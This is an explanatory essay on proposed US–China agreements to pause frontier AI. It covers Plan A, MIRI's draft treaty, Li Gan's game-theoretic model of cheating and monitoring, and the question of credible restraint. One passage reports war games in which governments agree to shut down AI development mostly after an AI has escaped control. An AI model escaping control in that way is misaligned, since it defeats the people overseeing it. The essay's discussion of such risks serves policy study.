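Neither government has proposed a limit on how capable AI may become, so the detailed plans for one come from outside researchers. Under two of these plans, the United States and China would stop advancing frontier AI (the most capable models) for several years or longer. A pause would last only if both countries preferred it to a race and each had time to respond if the other cheated. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published a model of how long those conditions could hold.

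### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released Plan A on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence, AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 without it. The story is a recommendation, not a prediction, and the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

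Plan A would not stop AI development straight away. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write it, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The two governments make a deal, which the story dates to 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones.
2. They move the chips into licensed data centres that both countries can audit.
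3. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models there, below a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
4. In 2035 the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then use huge numbers of these expert-level AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
5. Development restarts in 2040 if that work has succeeded. If it hasn't, the pause can continue.

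Developers would also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a serious concession to China, because American companies would lose their lead in methods. In return, the United States would lock in part of its lead in compute.

The number of chips would keep growing under the deal, which would make its collapse more dangerous. If developers were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, Kokotajlo thinks they might be only a month away by 2033. Plan A would therefore let each government destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could stop working unless the rival country regularly sent them a code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory.

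### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

MIRI published a stricter proposal, drafted by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. It would stop AI progress as soon as it took effect, possibly for decades, though people could keep using existing models. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a sixtieth of what the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it.

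Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. A council initially made up of the United States and China would run the agreement and could change the limits. Other countries would join over time. Members would pressure those that refused, first with sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting dangerous projects.

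| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| When progress stops | 2035, at the level of top human experts | When the agreement takes effect |
| How long it stops | About five years, or longer if needed | Until superintelligence would be safe |
| Large training runs | Only in audited data centres, below a shared ceiling | None above 10²⁴ operations |
| AI research | Developers publish it | Governments ban the dangerous parts |
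| What the United States gives up | Its lead in methods | Its technological lead in AI |

A country that expected to win a race would give up a lot under either plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will to adopt their draft.

### When secret cheating pays

Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Under the pause, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly keep advancing, which is called a breakout. The payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of controlling the most powerful AI, and the cost of development.

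| What a country does | What its rival does | The country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and never responds | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 and sole control is worth another 4, so a country that expects half the control values the future at 3 if there is no catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2 and advancing reduces it by 0.8. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. A successful breakout, in which one country advances alone and gains sole control, is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

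Without monitoring, each country would do better by advancing its AI regardless of what the other did, so both would race and get a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if its rival catches it in time and restarts its own programme, both get 1.0. A country that expects a 32% chance of being caught in time does no better by cheating than by complying.

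Inspectors therefore don't need to be almost certain of catching a cheat. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that doubted its rival's judgement would probably want stricter monitoring.

The follower in the model is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because 81% of its early progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Deterring cheating requires at least a 32% chance of detecting a breakout within 12 months, which means inspectors must be able to find a continuing violation in about 31 months on average. This level of monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86.

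Neither country would spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. With that much spending, inspectors could find a violation in 18 months on average, and would have a 32% chance of finding one within 6.89 months, the critical response window. If a country has less time than that to detect and answer a breakout, enough monitoring to deter one would cost more than the pause is worth.

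### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

The response window shrinks during a pause because both countries add chips while the best permitted models stay the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

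The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay it. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, a country that cheated could not catch up before development was due to restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

How long cooperation lasts also depends on how fast the leader can respond. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower's safety research matched the leader's, cooperation would last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

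These numbers are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious defeat, even if the follower's lead is temporary. In the same calculation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to reach AI better than top human experts, so the follower's breakout would achieve little if only finishing first mattered.

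The prediction that the window will shrink is more believable than any of the dates, because it follows from adding chips while the AI models stay frozen. A possible remedy is to prevent both countries from adding chips during the pause, since the window in the model would then stop shrinking.

Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. However, Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be brought under audit. A hidden project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, according to Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a covert project winning at under 10%. But the cheat in Gan's model only has to overtake a rival that has stopped, which is much easier than winning the whole race. The more a country could do with a temporary lead, such as launching cyberattacks,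 the more Gan's dates matter.

### Threats a country might not carry out

Monitoring deters cheating only if the other side would resume racing after discovering it. In Gan's main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. The AI Futures Project's own scenario is more dangerous, with an 80% chance that an immediate race ends in catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting, and the follower would know it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to resume racing becomes believable after about six months. At the usual monitoring cost, cooperation would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

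Plan A's threat to destroy data centres has a similar weakness. A government that destroyed its rival's new chips would expect to lose its own, along with the part of its economy that depended on them. Kokotajlo accepts that governments might hesitate if a violation would probably be harmless. He considers the prospect of these losses useful because it should stop governments from destroying chips over an ordinary trade dispute.

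*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that the two governments would have no agreed way to settle smaller disputes. In Plan A's story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. A government that had put its economy at its rival's mercy would reasonably want clearer rules. An author of the plan replied that publishing research and letting governments argue over each case would still be better than the current situation.

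### What the model implies about waiting to sign

Gan's model measures time from the start of the pause, and the paper does not cover what happens if the governments sign later. We can extend the model to a later signing by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the cost of monitoring and the response window.

The monitoring each country needs costs 0.383 times the price of one unit of monitoring, divided by the response window in months. The 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is at Gan's payoffs. Both countries will pay for the monitoring if it costs no more than 1.5.

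| | Price of one unit | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 27 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| Sign later, after both halve | 13.5 | 6 months | 0.86 |
| Sign later, price down by a quarter | 20.25 | 6 months | 1.29 |
| Sign later, price down by three-quarters | 6.75 | 6 months | 0.43 |

Waiting helps only if the price of monitoring falls by a larger percentage than the response window. Halving both leaves the countries' margin for error unchanged. If the window halves but the price falls by only a quarter, an agreement is still possible, but the margin is smaller.

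The case for waiting is stronger when monitoring is too expensive at first. At a price of 54, the countries could not start a pause even with a 12-month window, because monitoring would cost 1.72. If three years of engineering reduced the price to 20 while the window fell to eight months, monitoring would cost 0.96 and a pause would become possible. Once the price stopped falling, further delay would erode that gain.

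Nobody has measured either rate. The monitoring devices might take two to five years to develop, and their price would probably fall in steps as they started to work. The window before signing need not shrink as it does during a pause, because the leader is still advancing, but it would shrink if China got closer to the United States in compute. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

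American policy could also lengthen the window. In the model, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Better security at American laboratories might therefore help a future pause more than tighter chip controls, which also encourage buyers to hide chips.

A frightening accident could also change the payoffs by convincing both governments that racing is worse than they had thought, and they would then pay for more monitoring. But the accident may not come in time. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and companies. The players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually only after an AI had escaped control.

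Scher and colleagues add that delay makes rapid AI self-improvement and the spread of chips more likely, and that some advances could make monitoring impossible. Even much cheaper devices would not make up for that.

### When a shift in power defeats a deal

Even if a deal is easy to monitor, a country may refuse it if it expects to be much weaker later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that states can fight even when both would prefer a settlement and neither has any secrets. This can happen when power is shifting greatly and quickly, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to accept today's terms once it is stronger.

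Suppose countries A and B can share benefits of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If they fought now, A would get 70 and B 10, and the fight would destroy the other 20. A deal that gave A 80 and B 20 would be better for both. But suppose that a year from now A would get only 40 from a fight. B would then have no reason to leave A with more than 40. Before then, B can give A at most the first year's 10, so A can count on only 50 from a deal and fights now to get 70.

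If A declined more slowly and could still get 62 from a fight a year later, it could count on 72 and would accept the deal. The total to be shared is the same in both cases, and only the size of the shift within the year differs.

Plan A could weaken the United States' bargaining position, because American companies would publish their methods and China would then need the deal less. China might demand a larger share of compute or refuse further inspections. The American lead in compute and the power to destroy new data centres would partly offset this, but China could not unlearn the methods. The two countries could reduce the problem by trading smaller concessions. For example, American companies could release one group of methods each time China opened a group of data centres to audit.

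Without a deal, China might fear a sudden decline. If American AI began to improve itself rapidly, Beijing might expect to lose any influence over what happened next. Sabotage or even an attack could then seem better than waiting. Powell's argument therefore gives each government a reason to act early against the other.

Gan points out that a pause differs from Powell's account because the visible gap between the two countries' models does not change while each country's ability to break out grows as it adds chips. Governments that watched only the models could miss this shift.

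The end of a pause could cause another sudden shift. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. That is shorter than Gan's critical window, but an open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breakout because the other side can restart the same day.

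### Which side would rather wait

The United States has an obvious reason to delay a deal, because it is ahead and the November chip rule could increase its lead in compute. Kokotajlo thinks American leaders are more likely than Chinese leaders to worry about losing control of AI. But he leans towards thinking the United States will be less willing than China to make a deal, since a country that is winning can easily believe that all is well.

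A larger American lead would give the United States longer to respond if China broke out of a pause. But if American leaders expected to win most of the control in a race, China would have less to gain from a pause that preserved that lead. In Gan's model, raising the leader's share of control from 50% to 55% shortens cooperation from 18.9 months to 10.8. At 60%, cooperation lasts only 2.9 months, because the follower has more reason to cheat and will pay less for monitoring. If Washington waits until it is stronger, it may therefore have to give up some of its added strength to get an agreement that China will keep.

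Washington could slow down first, without a deal. Kokotajlo now favours this, and suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute for serving customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that progress would slow by 25 to 50%. He also expects China to slow down, because much of its progress comes from copying American work. Gan's model similarly suggests that the leader could stop completely for 12 months before the follower overtook it. But this isn't independent support, because Gan fitted the model to estimates from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

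China's case for waiting is that it may catch up without a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Beijing would accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid falling behind. China already leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other industries, so its leaders may not believe that an American lead of several months in AI could be decisive. A Plan A author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. In general, the side falling behind should want a deal more.

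That reply assumes the two governments agree about who is falling behind. If each expects to be ahead in a few years, neither feels the pressure. Trump and Xi reportedly both expect this of their countries in general. If China waits until the two countries are nearly equal, it might get better terms, but the response window could then be too short for the pause to work. With equal compute and a six-month gap, a pause could not begin at Gan's usual monitoring cost, though it could if monitoring cost half as much.

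Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who may inspect military sites. This is a fair criticism of Plan A's story, in which China agrees fairly readily. The plan is more flexible than the story. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiators could add concessions to either side until both accepted. But both governments would have to want a pause before they negotiated its terms, and neither has shown that it wants one.

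### Whether the leader can promise restraint

If China expected the United States to use superior AI against it, an ordinary pause would not reassure it for long. The United States could try to promise restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made that easy. They stress that such an overwhelming advantage may never be possible. But rivals who believe it is possible may still be tempted to attack first.

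Governments usually make promises believable by ensuring that they would lose a lot by breaking them. This is harder when breaking the promise could bring enormous power. For example, if an aggressive American government would gain 100 by using its advantage, it would have to expect to lose more than 100 to be deterred.

| Measure | Why it might not reassure China |
|---|---|
| A public promise | The damage to America's reputation might cost only 20 |
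| An expensive gesture made in advance | The money is gone either way, so it does not affect the later choice |
| A deposit returned only if the promise is kept | The deposit would have to be worth more than 100 |
| AI that refuses to help attack other countries | China could not easily check every model or its successors |

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why these measures are weaker for AI than for most promises. First, the balance of power would change, so a deposit that seems huge today might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Second, intentions change, because a new president may want different things and a serving one may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

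Complete reassurance is therefore unlikely, but it may not be necessary. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and a 60% chance that it would then use that advantage against them. The combined risk is 30%. If they would consider an attack only above 25%, American policies that lowered the second figure to 45% would be enough, since they would reduce the combined risk to 22.5%. China might also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise not to use it against China would not have to be permanent.

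Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Regular talks would let Chinese officials see whether American intentions were changing, though private assurances are easy to give and prove little. The two governments could hold these talks through the AI dialogue they have already agreed to, but the next president could abandon it.

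Plan A's exposed data centres would work somewhat like a deposit. If the United States raced ahead, China could destroy the new American chips, and a future president could not remove that threat just by making a statement. But the arrangement would work only if China noticed the American move in time and was prepared to lose its own new chips in return. If AI had already given the United States a decisive advantage, destroying the data centres might be too late.
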